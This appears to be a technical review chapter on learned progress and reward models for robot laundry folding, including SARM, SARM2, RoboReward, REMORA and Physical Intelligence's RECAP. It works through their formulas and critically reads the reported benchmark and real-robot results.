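For short tasks, a reward that marks only success or failure at the end can be enough if it is correct. Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots on three tasks using rewards that a vision-language model had learned to predict. The robots learned nearly as fast as they did with the simulator's own success signal when the model predicted progress, but did much worse when it predicted only success or failure. The simulator's signal was also just success or failure, so the problem must have been errors in the model's predictions. These errors likely did more harm because mistaking a failure for a success changes the reward from 0 to 1, while a small error in estimated progress changes it only slightly.

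### Why the clock is a poor guide

The easiest way to label progress is by elapsed time. In a successful recording of length T, the image at time t gets the label t/T, so labels rise steadily from 0 to 1 and nobody has to annotate the images. ReWiND, a reward model that Jiahui Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, is trained on labels of this kind.

Labelling progress by the fraction of time elapsed may be good enough for picking up a cup, which takes about as long every time. But the time needed to flatten a shirt depends on how it landed and how skilful the operator is. Suppose one operator flattens a shirt in 20 seconds and finishes the whole job in 100, while another takes 240 seconds to flatten it and finishes in 300. The flattened shirt looks the same in both recordings, but its label is 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SARM* that labels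 for a flattened shirt spread over this same range. A model that minimises squared error on these two recordings would predict 0.5 for the flattened shirt. Training on such different labels for shirts that look the same also makes every other label harder to fit.

### Measuring progress by stages

SARM (stage-aware reward modelling) measures progress using a list of stages instead of elapsed time. Annotators watched recordings of people folding T-shirts by remote control and marked the first and last frame of each stage. The simpler of two lists had five stages: grabbing the shirt, moving it to the centre of the table, flattening it, folding it, and putting it in a corner.

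The program then calculates what share of the time each stage takes on average. If recording i lasts Tᵢ and spends Lᵢₖ of that time on stage k, the average share over M recordings is

$$\bar{\alpha}_k = \frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{L_{1k}}{T_1} + \frac{L_{2k}}{T_2} + \cdots + \frac{L_{Mk}}{T_M}\right)$$

An image in stage k gets the shares of all the earlier stages, plus part of the share for its own stage:

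$$y_t = \sum_{j<k}\bar{\alpha}_j + \bar{\alpha}_k\,\tau_t$$

Here τₜ is the fraction of the current stage's time that has passed, from 0 to 1. With only three stages, the two operators' recordings might look like this:

| | Flatten | Fold | Put away |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recording | 20 s (0.20) | 60 s (0.60) | 20 s (0.20) |
| Second recording | 240 s (0.80) | 45 s (0.15) | 15 s (0.05) |
| Average share | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

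A flattened shirt now has a label of 0.5 in both recordings. Halfway through the folding, the label is 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.5, or about 0.69, in both. A label based on elapsed time would have been 0.50 in the first recording and 0.88 in the second. In the real data, the five stages had shares of 5%, 5%, 25%, 55% and 10%.

The method fixes the labels only at the boundaries between stages. Within a stage, progress is still measured by elapsed time, so the second operator's label keeps rising through all 240 seconds of struggling. Every complete recording also ends at 1, whether the shirt is neat or merely folded. The score measures how far the robot has got through the routine much more than it measures the quality of the fold.

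Two neural networks learn to predict the labels. Both receive the first image of the attempt, eight recent images taken a second apart, and the positions of the robot's joints. The first network estimates the stage, and the second uses that estimate to predict the fraction τ. If the networks predict "fold" and 0.4, the score in the example is 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.65. If the first network had wrongly predicted flattening, the same 0.4 would give a score of only 0.2.

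The training recordings contained almost no setbacks, because the researchers excluded any in which the operator made a serious mistake. To give the networks examples of progress falling, they used a technique from ReWiND and added up to four earlier frames, in reverse order, to the end of a training sequence. This teaches the networks that later images can show less progress, although a folding video played backwards doesn't look much like a robot crumpling a shirt.

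### Scoring real attempts

Chen and colleagues measured SARM's error on human demonstrations it hadn't seen. They also had it sort 36 real attempts by robots: 12 successes, 12 partial successes and 12 failures. An attempt counted as a predicted success if its final score was above 0.8 and its average score over the last third was above 0.6. The program divided the rest into partial successes and failures by their average score.

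| Model | Squared error on demonstrations | Attempts sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| SARM | 0.009 | 35 of 36 |
| SARM without reversed frames | 0.008 | 30 of 36 |
| ReWiND | 0.019 | 27 of 36 |
| LIV | 0.021 | 24 of 36 |
| VLC | 0.083 | 12 of 36 |
| GVL | 0.064 | 11 of 36 |

The paper gives the second result as a score called ρ, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by 36. It is not a correlation coefficient, although it looks like one. SARM scores 0.94 and ReWiND scores 0.50. LIV is a reward model that learned from kitchen videos, VLC is a vision-language model trained to give rising scores, and GVL uses a vision-language model without further training. Random guessing would sort about 12 attempts correctly, and VLC got 12 by classifying every attempt as a success.

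The demonstration errors favour SARM because the correct answers came from its own stage annotations. They also can't show whether a model rates failures too highly, because demonstrations contain hardly any failures. Removing the reversed frames made the error on demonstrations slightly smaller, but the model then sorted five more attempts wrongly because it overrated failures.

ReWiND and SARM scored one failed attempt differently. The robot had nearly folded the shirt when it suddenly crumpled it and put it in the corner where finished shirts go. ReWiND's score was high at the end, probably because the final position resembled a finished job. SARM's score followed the shirt's actual condition.

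SARM's lead was much smaller on a second task, unloading dishes from a rack. It sorted 30 of 36 attempts correctly, and ReWiND sorted 28. Unloading is shorter and doesn't involve cloth, so the stages have less to correct.

### Copying the parts that make progress

A progress score can be used to select the parts of demonstrations worth copying, which can improve behaviour cloning without any trial and error. **Reward-aligned behaviour cloning**, which Chen and colleagues introduced along with SARM, gives more weight to the parts of a recording where the score rises.

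The program takes the score φ at some moment and again 25 actions later, a little under a second, and calculates the difference:

$$\hat{r} = \phi(o_{t+25}) - \phi(o_t)$$

If the score falls, the recorded movement gets a weight of 0, so the policy doesn't learn from it at all. If the score rises by more than 0.01, the weight is 1. A robot that kept up that pace would finish the shirt in about 83 seconds, and only the best 5% or so of the demonstrations were that fast. Between these limits, the weight depends on the average change μ and the standard deviation σ over the data so far:

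$$w = \frac{\hat{r} - (\mu - 2\sigma)}{4\sigma}$$

The program limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. With an average change of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.003, for example, the weights would be:

| Change in score | Weight |
|---|---|
| −0.003 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.004 | 0.50 |
| 0.012 | 1 |

Training then minimises the weighted average of the usual cloning loss.

The weights favour speed, because a faster operator makes more progress per second. This makes sense when slowness comes from fumbling. But an operator who stops to smooth out a wrinkle hardly advances through the stages, so the smoothing gets little weight in training.

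Chen and colleagues collected 200 hours of T-shirt folding and trained four policies, all starting from π₀, an openly released robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence. The first copied all the data. The second copied only the recordings shorter than two minutes, which totaled 20 hours. The other two used reward-aligned cloning on all the data, one with ReWiND's scores and one with SARM's. Each policy made 12 attempts per task, four with each of three shirts.

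| Training | Fold a flattened shirt | Fold a crumpled shirt from a box |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning, all data | 1 of 12 (8%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| Plain cloning, recordings under two minutes | 7 of 12 (58%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |
| Reward-aligned cloning, ReWiND | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Reward-aligned cloning, SARM | 10 of 12 (83%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |

The paper's summary compares 83% and 67% with the 8% and 0% for plain cloning on all the data. For flattened shirts, most of that gain comes from discarding slow recordings, and the remaining difference between 7 and 10 successes could be due to chance. The result for crumpled shirts is much stronger, because neither plain-cloning policy succeeded at the end of training and the two had only one success between them in a test halfway through. Short recordings probably came disproportionately from shirts that were easy to flatten, so the policy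 trained only on those recordings may have had little chance to learn to handle difficult shirts.

The two reward-aligned policies differed only in the model that supplied the scores. The policy that used the better model's scores did better on both tasks, but with 12 attempts each, 8 successes against 3 is suggestive at most.

### One model for many tasks

SARM needs new annotations and new training for every task. SARM2, from an overlapping group of researchers, replaces the separate list of stages for each task with a single list of 21 basic actions, such as pulling and pouring. These actions made up more than 90% of 200 hours of recordings from 100 tasks. One network labels the current action as one of the 21 or as "other". A second network receives this label and the name of the task, and predicts progress. It combines the outputs of several small networks, called experts, in a way that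 depends on the type of action, so it can handle folding and pouring differently.

There is a catch in how SARM2 defines progress. The second network learns to predict the remaining time as a negative fraction:

$$r_t = -\frac{T-t}{T} = \frac{t}{T} - 1$$

This is the elapsed-time label minus 1, the same kind of target that RECAP's value function uses. Chen and colleagues chose this label because it was easier to adapt to robot attempts of varying length. Knowing the current action should help the network interpret an image, but the label for a flattened shirt still depends on how long each operator took to flatten it.

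SARM2 still did better than the alternatives in its developers' tests on ten tasks. Its average squared error was 0.020, 44% lower than the 0.036 of a version of ReWiND trained on the same tasks. The abstract reports an 80% reduction over the strongest baselines, but that figure matches only the comparison with general-purpose models that weren't trained on these tasks. Adding five unusual tasks, such as cleaning a whiteboard, also reduced the error on the five ordinary ones from 0.010 to 0.006, so the tasks seem to have enough in common for training one model on all of them to help.

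Reweighting also helped with shorts. Reward-aligned cloning with SARM2's scores succeeded in 6 of 12 attempts on flat shorts and 5 of 12 on crumpled ones, while plain cloning succeeded once on flat shorts and never on crumpled ones.

### Asking a general-purpose model

A laundry would save a lot of work if a vision-language model could already recognize a folded towel, with no further annotation or training. Two methods take this approach.

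GVL (2024) gives the model the frames of a recording in shuffled order and prompts it to estimate how complete the task is in each. If the frames were in order, the model could simply give each one a higher number than the last. TOPReward (2026) prompts the model to judge whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as its measure of progress. This probability can rise gradually during an attempt, even while the model's most likely answer remains "false".

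These methods did badly when other researchers tested them on long tasks. GVL didn't recognise any of the 12 successful T-shirt folds in the SARM tests. The SARM2 tests scored how well each method sorted attempts at a task, on a scale from −1 to 1. TOPReward scored −0.22 for folding shorts and −0.44 for cleaning a whiteboard, mainly because it rated attempts too highly, while SARM2 scored 0.83 and 0.67. SARM2's developers ran this comparison on their own robot and tasks, so it isn't neutral. They also used a fairly small vision-language model for TOPReward, with 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might have done better.

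The GVL paper also introduced a popular test for such models, called value-order correlation. It measures how well the ranking of the scores agrees with the order of the frames in time, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. This is sensible for a recording in which everything goes well, but it penalizes a model for correctly scoring a setback. For example, if a robot drops a shirt halfway and recovers, its real progress at five moments might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. A model that predicts these numbers exactly gets a correlation of 0.9, while one that ignores the images and raises its score with every frame gets 1.

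### Training a judge on robot data

Other researchers train vision-language models to score robots. Their main difficulty is a shortage of failures, because most large robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues created failures for their RoboReward models from existing recordings by cutting successful videos short, before the task was complete, and by changing the instruction that went with a video. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot, and a partial success if it is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf. They also included real attempts that people had graded.

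Their models give one grade at the end of an attempt, from 1 to 5:

- **1:** nothing relevant to the task has changed.
- **2:** there is a small but insufficient change.
- **3:** there is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
- **4:** a single minor requirement is unmet.
- **5:** every requirement is met.

For towels, someone still has to decide what the requirements are, just as someone had to decide what "neatly" meant for the T-shirt robot.

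When the researchers trained their smaller model without the artificial failures, its average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 grades.

The accompanying benchmark has 2,831 attempts with grades that people checked. The researchers tested 22 models on it, including these:

| Model | Average error in grades |
|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
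| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |

A model that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2 if all five grades were equally common. The best model did much better than that, but was still off by two-thirds of a grade on average. The general-purpose models in the table date from 2025, and newer versions may well score higher.

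The error also varies widely between robots, which the averages don't show. The best model's error was 1.394 on recordings of one two-armed robot, about twice its overall average. Folding usually takes two arms, so the overall average isn't a reliable guide for a laundry.

Robometer (2026), by Anthony Liang and colleagues, learns to predict progress and success and to compare pairs of attempts. The comparisons let it learn from failed attempts, where it is hard to say how complete the task was. Large Reward Models (2026), by Yanru Wu and colleagues, also trains vision-language models to score outcomes and progress on a wide range of tasks. In the SARM2 tests, training on the ten tasks cut Robometer's squared error from 0.093 to 0.043, which was still slightly higher than the error of ReWiND, a far smaller model.

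### Does a better judge give a better robot?

In the simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the robot trained on it. They then had a real arm practise two short tasks that RoboReward hadn't been trained on, putting a toy monkey on a towel and opening a drawer. Each result comes from 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Monkey | Drawer |
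|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The order matches the benchmark, where RoboReward was more accurate than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The person did best on both tasks, but these gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance.

The SARM2 experiments give a similar ranking for longer tasks. All the robots started from the same policy and practised for three rounds, but each robot used a different reward. The researchers had trained both Robometer and SARM2 on the ten tasks and on labelled attempts by the robot.

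| Reward during practice | Flat shorts | Crumpled shorts | Whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| A person's verdict at the end | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Robometer | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
| SARM2 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

Here the robot trained on the person's verdicts performed worst, even though those verdicts were presumably the most accurate. They came only at the end, so they didn't indicate which movements deserved credit. For a task that takes several minutes, a robot may learn more from a somewhat inaccurate score at every moment than from a perfect one at the end.

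Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that a score which improves a robot isn't necessarily a faithful measure of progress, because the robot's success also depends on how it explores, how its policy is built and how people reset the scene between attempts. For example, a score based only on how flat a towel looks could help a robot that usually fails at flattening, but it would be a poor measure of progress because it would probably fall as soon as the folding begins. An accurate score can also be useless for training if it is too noisy from one moment to the next or takes too long to compute. Large vision-language models are often too slow to run at every step.

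The survey therefore separates several kinds of evidence that papers tend to report together. A small error against labelled progress shows that the model's scores are about right. A correct ordering of frames shows only that the scores usually rise with time. Picking the better of two attempts shows that the model can compare them, even if neither score means anything on its own. A tester can check whether the model takes the task into account by changing the instruction and seeing whether the score changes. Without this check, a model that rewards any purposeful movement could look accurate.

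### Mistakes and recoveries

Tests on smooth demonstrations can't show whether a model detects when something goes wrong. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, built from 3,156 recordings of two logistics tasks. In one, a robot turns parcels so their labels are visible. In the other, it picks up medicine bottles, scans them and puts them in a basket. Annotators marked the stages of each task, as in SARM, and every frame in which the robot was making an error, such as closing its gripper on nothing or dropping a bottle.

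The correct score falls during an error, no faster than it had been rising before, and then climbs again towards the end of the stage. If the score was rising by 0.002 per frame, a bottle error of average length (55 frames, or just under two seconds) would lower it by 0.11. The size of this drop is a convention and doesn't measure how much progress the robot lost. Errors of the same length lower the score by the same amount if it had been rising at the same rate, even though a dropped bottle may send the robot back to the start and an empty grasp requires only a second try.

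The researchers compared SARM with their own model, REMORA, which they designed to address two weaknesses of earlier models. One is limited memory. SARM uses about eight seconds of images plus the first frame, so it can miss earlier events. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem for tasks with repeated steps, in which a robot picking up its second object looks just like one picking up its first. REMORA keeps a running summary of everything the robot's cameras have recorded during the attempt.

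The other weakness is that a model trained to minimise squared error averages the possible answers. If an image could come from a stage at 0.2 or one at 0.8, the model predicts about 0.5, even though the robot is not at that stage. REMORA instead assigns a probability to each of 201 possible scores and picks the peak closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, this gave an average error of 0.033, compared with 0.060 when using the median of the same probabilities.

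| Task | Test recordings with an error | REMORA's average error | SARM's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 1 of 196 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| Bottles | 25 of 120 | 0.033 | 0.035 |

REMORA outperforms SARM most clearly on parcels, where only one test recording contains a mistake. On bottles, where mistakes are common, the two models are almost equally accurate, and SARM is better at putting moments in the right order (rank correlation of 0.978, against 0.959 for REMORA). REMORA's scores are much smoother on both tasks. Both models make larger errors on bottles than on parcels, perhaps because the bottle recordings contain more mistakes or because the tasks are different.

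These averages are a poor measure of whether a model detects mistakes. Error frames make up only about 3% of the annotated bottle frames, so a model could miss many of them and still have a low average error. Wang and colleagues report no separate figure for those frames. Their tasks also involve no cloth. Every recording in the benchmark ends in success, so the benchmark can't test whether a model would detect that a robot has failed and stopped attempting the task.

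## How does a robot use a learned score to improve through practice?

A robot that copies recordings of two-minute folds will also take about two minutes, and distribution shift leaves it badly prepared for its own mistakes. According to *π\*0.6* (2025), a post by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, getting a robot to succeed half the time with demonstrations alone isn't hard, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

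Practice gives the robot examples of its own mistakes. A robot that often grips two layers of cloth will soon have many recordings of towels hanging by two layers. Engineers can't simply train the policy to copy these recordings, because it would learn to repeat the mistake. They need a score that separates the movements worth repeating from the others.

### One round of practice

Physical Intelligence's method for improving a robot through practice is RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it to train a robot policy of the same name to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. They published a revised version of the paper at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in 2026.

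The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, followed by demonstrations of the task it will practise. Each round of practice then has four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong.
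2. Engineers train a value function on all the data for the task so far.
3. A program uses the value function to compute the advantage of each recorded movement, and marks the movement as good or not good.
4. Engineers retrain the policy on all the recordings, good and bad, with the marker as an extra input.

When the robot performs a task, the policy always receives the "good" marker, so it produces the kind of movement that had this marker in the recordings. Freeform Preference Learning does the same with its scores for speed and smoothness.

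Each round restarts from the general model instead of the previous round's policy, which Amin and colleagues found helped prevent drift. In the 2026 version, they report that a round took an average of roughly 200 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

The reward has the same form as the one Yang and colleagues later used for their T-shirt robot, with a penalty for every step and a large one for failure. The value function therefore learns to predict how many steps remain before success, as a negative number. The program divides this number by the length of the longest attempt at the task, so values run from −1 to 0. A value of 0 means the task is complete, and failed attempts get very low values.

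The value function divides the range of possible values into 201 bins and gives each bin a probability. Its prediction is the average of the bin values, weighted by those probabilities. The robot makes 50 movements, or steps, a second. If the longest attempt lasts 200 seconds, it has 10,000 steps, and neighbouring bins are 50 steps, or one second, apart.

### A bad grasp and a crooked fold

A robot's mistake may not cause a failure until much later. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, into an espresso machine because it picked up the portafilter at the wrong angle earlier. Working out which of the robot's movements caused a success or failure is called **credit assignment**.

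RECAP does this by comparing two predictions:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here V(oₜ) is the predicted value now, V(oₜ₊ₙ) is the predicted value N steps later, and the sum is the reward collected in between. During practice, N is 50 steps, or one second. Each second uses 50 of the 10,000 steps, which gives a scaled reward of −0.005.

Suppose a robot is about to grasp a shirt, and the value function predicts that it needs another 60 seconds, or 3,000 steps. The value is then −0.300. These invented numbers show what might happen next:

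| What the robot does in one second | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps the shirt about as well as usual | −0.300 | −0.295 | 0 |
| Grasps it unusually well | −0.300 | −0.280 | +0.015 |
| Grips two layers | −0.300 | −0.400 | −0.105 |
| Ten seconds after gripping two layers, makes a crooked fold | −0.350 | −0.345 | 0 |

The bad grasp has an advantage of −0.105, which corresponds to 1,050 steps or 21 seconds of lost time. The crooked fold has an advantage of zero, because the value estimate already reflects the bad grasp by then. The grasp, which caused the problem, therefore gets the "not good" marker, and the later fold is not penalized for it.

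This depends on the value function recognising the bad grasp within a second. If the second layer is hidden from the cameras, the prediction will fall only when the cloth comes up crooked, and the marker will go to a lifting movement that didn't cause the problem. The value function also has to learn from earlier attempts that a double grip leads to delays. In the SARM2 experiments with crumpled shorts, a single verdict per attempt didn't help the robot. RECAP also gets only one verdict per attempt, but its value function was trained on far more demonstrations and it uses hundreds of attempts in a round, which may be why it can turn those verdicts into useful advantages.

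### Good, not good and corrected

A movement gets the good marker if its advantage is above a threshold, which need not be zero. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from each round of practice passes. For T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, they let only about 10% pass. The marked movements are then mostly those in which the robot made unusually fast progress.

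An operator's corrections always get the good marker, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that an operator may not choose the best movement and that taking over disrupts the attempt. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself, and leave the finer details to practice. With T-shirts and shorts, they stopped using corrections. The robot was nearly as fast as the expert who had collected the data, which made it hard for anyone to step in and do better.

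### Staying close to a reference policy

Choosing actions only to maximize predicted value would be risky. The value function is trained on recorded movements, so its predictions for very different movements are little better than guesses. For example, if the recordings don't include a robot whipping a shirt through the air at twice the usual speed, the value function might wrongly predict that doing so would produce a fast, neat fold.

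The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from a **reference policy**, here the mixture of operators and earlier robot policies that produced the recordings:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\left[D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right]$$

The first part is the usual expected return. D measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the reference policy's in the same situation, and β sets the price of that difference. For the most common choice of D, known as the KL divergence, the solution is

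$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(o,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new policy makes high-advantage movements more often than the reference policy does, and low-advantage movements less often. A high β keeps the two policies nearly the same.

RECAP uses a closely related formula that replaces the exponential with the good marker, I:

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}\right)^{\kappa}$$

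The fraction compares how common a movement is among the good examples with how common it is overall, and κ controls how strongly the policy favours the good examples. If κ is 1, the formula reduces to π<sub>ref</sub>(a | I, o), which is what the retrained policy produces when it receives the good marker, so nobody has to calculate the fraction.

For example, suppose that in the recordings the robot pinches a corner from above 70% of the time and slides a finger under it 30% of the time, and that 30% of the pinches and 80% of the slides have the good marker. Good pinches then make up 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 of all grasps, and good slides make up 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. When given the good marker, the robot slides its finger under the corner 0.24/0.45, or 53%, of the time. Raising κ to 2 would increase this to 75%.

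Practice can then continue with more slides in the data. But if the robot and its operators had never slid a finger under a corner, the reference probability would be zero and would stay zero however large κ was. Staying close to the reference prevents wild movements, but it also keeps the robot from inventing a better grasp. The robot has to make the better grasp by chance, or an operator has to show it, which is why Amin and colleagues describe their approach to exploration as naive. The limit isn't absolute, because a neural network can produce movements slightly different from any in its training data.

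They mostly keep κ at 1 and use the threshold to make the policy more selective. High values of κ can push the robot towards the extremes of what it has learned and make its movements too aggressive.

### Folding laundry against the clock

Amin and colleagues tested three versions of the laundry task on a robot with two arms and simple grippers:

| Version | Garments | Success means | Time limit | Data from practice |
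|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | A T-shirt or shorts from a basket | Folded and stacked in the top right corner of the table | 200 seconds | 300 attempts in each of two rounds |
| Diverse | 11 types, including towels, jeans and socks | Correctly folded and placed on a stack on the table | 500 seconds | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections |
| Collar | One orange T-shirt, laid flat | Correctly folded, with the collar centred and facing up | 200 seconds | 600 attempts in each of two rounds |

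The most informative baseline is a policy that started from the same general model and was then trained to copy hand-picked demonstrations of the task. Compared with this baseline, RECAP more than doubled throughput (successful folds per hour) on diverse laundry and cut the failure rate by about half. The researchers trained on all 11 types of laundry but measured performance only on button-up shirts, one of the hardest, so the results don't show how well the robot folds other items, such as towels.

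Throughput rose more than the fall in failures alone would suggest. For example, if the success rate had risen from 60% to 80%, failures would have halved, but the robot would have folded only a third more shirts in the same number of attempts. The rest of the gain would have to come from shorter attempts, either because the robot folded faster or because fewer attempts ran to the time limit.

With T-shirts and shorts, the copying policy already succeeded nearly every time. Two rounds of practice, without corrections, still increased throughput by 50%. The first round brought the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster. Diverse laundry was the only task in the paper with a final success rate below 90%.

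The extra data may explain some of these gains, since the baseline never saw the robot's own attempts. To test how much the method matters, Amin and colleagues trained the robot on the same data with two other methods on the simple task. Advantage-weighted regression, which copies better movements more strongly, much like reward-aligned cloning, reached a reasonable success rate but was much slower. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, needed such tight limits on each update that it improved little. Both fell far short of RECAP. However, the company's researchers tuned all three methods themselves, and in Torne and colleagues' simulated tests, RECAP did only about as well as a form of weighted regression that used a different reward.

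The 2026 version adds a policy trained without the robot's own attempts, and this policy also did worse than the full method. Amin and colleagues report that how useful corrections are compared with independent practice varies by task, and that using both generally works best.

The robot also folded laundry for over two hours without interruption in a home that was new to it. Physical Intelligence reports 50 garments that the robot hadn't seen before, or at least 2.4 minutes each on average. This is good evidence that the robot can keep working in an unfamiliar place, but weaker evidence of how well it folds, because the company gives no success rate for the 50 garments and no comparison with the policy before practice.

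### A stricter rule about the collar

The collar task shows how people can change what the robot treats as a good fold. The researchers laid the T-shirt flat in a position from which the copying policy often folded it wrongly, for instance with the collar facing down. They labelled an attempt a success only if the collar was centred and facing up, so nobody had to write a formula for finding a collar in an image. After two rounds of practice, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

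The labels alone may not have been enough. Amin and colleagues describe this result in their main text as learning without interventions or additional demonstrations, but their appendix lists 280 and 378 episodes with corrections alongside about 1,000 of the robot's own attempts. If the appendix is right, operators may have shown the robot how to get the collar facing up, so that the labels only had to reinforce this behavior.

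In either case, the researchers still had to specify the goal, which they did in the instructions to the people who label the attempts. These annotators judge several aspects of each attempt, such as the quality of the fold and where the robot put the garment, and a rule combines their answers into a single success or failure. Two laundries with the same robots and software could get different folds by giving their annotators different instructions, for example about whether collars matter.

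Because every second lowers the score, a shirt that barely passes after 60 seconds scores higher than a perfectly folded one after 70. If annotators accept slightly crooked hems, practice will push the robot towards crooked hems whenever they save time.

### Tests by other groups

Other researchers have to reimplement RECAP to test it. *RePO-VLA* (2026) notes that the official code and trained models were not available, and its comparison uses an open-source reproduction of one part of the method.

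*ViVa* (2026) applied two versions of RECAP to shirt folding, both starting from an imitation-trained policy that succeeded 50% of the time. With a value function based on a vision-language model, as in the original RECAP, two rounds of practice raised the success rate to 70%. With one based on a video-generation model, the success rate reached 90%. The success rates on all three tasks are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten trials each, so the differences could partly be luck. But the results are consistent with Physical Intelligence's and suggest that a better value function can make practice more effective.

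*Learning to Fold*, which came second in the contest's real-world final, combined RECAP's markers with advantage weighting. In its account, a robot can improve by folding more cleanly on the first try or by learning to rescue a fold that has gone wrong. The combination worked very well for the first, but the contest's clean demonstrations offered little to learn rescues from. This fits the formula for staying close to a reference policy, which can make a rescue more common only if some recording already contains one.

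### Practising the last millimetre

Retraining a model with billions of parameters is a slow way to improve one difficult second of a task. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), also from Physical Intelligence, describes a faster method, which leaves the large model unchanged and trains two small networks while the robot practises.

The small networks need a compact description of what the robot sees. Xu and colleagues therefore train an encoder to compress the large model's internal representation of the images into a single list of numbers, the **RL token**, and a decoder to reconstruct that representation from the token. The decoder has only the token to work from, so the token has to retain most of the useful information.

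One small network, the critic, predicts how well a short sequence of movements will turn out. The other, the actor, receives the sequence that the large model proposes and edits it. The actor's training minimises

$$-Q(x, a) + \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde{a}\rVert^2$$

Here x is the RL token together with readings from the robot's body, a is the edited sequence, ã is the large model's proposal and Q is the critic's prediction. The second term is another penalty for leaving a reference, here the squared distance between a and ã. When Xu and colleagues removed this penalty, performance fell more than when they removed any other part of the method. Without it, the actor had to search every possible movement with only the critic to guide it.

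The robot used the method to practise driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. A person marked each attempt as a success or a failure and could take over when the robot got stuck. The robot made 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, which produced between 15 minutes and five hours of data. On the hardest part of the screw task, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%.

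Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives median times for the Ethernet cable, in steps of a fiftieth of a second:

| Who plugs in the cable | Median steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The robot before practice | 228 | 4.6 |
| A person using remote control | 146 | 2.9 |
| The robot after practice | 66 | 1.3 |

After practice, half of the robot's attempts were faster than every human demonstration. The robot had also learned to press on the connector and wiggle it when the first try failed, which no operator had shown it. So a penalty for leaving the reference doesn't always stop a robot from learning new movements, at least when they are small changes to old ones.

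None of the four tasks involves cloth. The method might suit a short, delicate part of folding, such as separating one layer of a towel from the next, but it would not help with a mistake that shows up only a minute later. A person also has to decide when the small networks take over from the large model during practice, although the large model can learn to decide this afterwards. Xu and colleagues suggest that reward models and progress scores could replace some of the human work.

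### Fewer corrections, fewer specialists

In π\*0.6, each task requires separate practice and produces a separate specialised policy. *π0.7* (2026), a later general model from Physical Intelligence, learned partly from recordings of those specialists practising. Each recording was labelled with its speed, its quality and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot works, the model receives a request for high speed, top quality and no mistakes. The model performed about as well as the specialists without further training for each task, and it had higher throughput on diverse laundry. Versions trained without the labels, or without any of the robots' own attempts, did worse on every task from the π\*0.6 experiments. A company can therefore reuse the results of earlier practice, but a person or an automated system still has to grade the recordings.

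*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) removes the need for new corrections during practice by pooling data from up to 96 robots. Operators only label each attempt a success or a failure and reset the scene. When a robot fails, a program takes roughly the last three seconds before the failure and searches the fleet's successful attempts for the ten with the most similar moments. The policy then trains more often on what the robots did at those moments, and it never copies a movement from a failed attempt.

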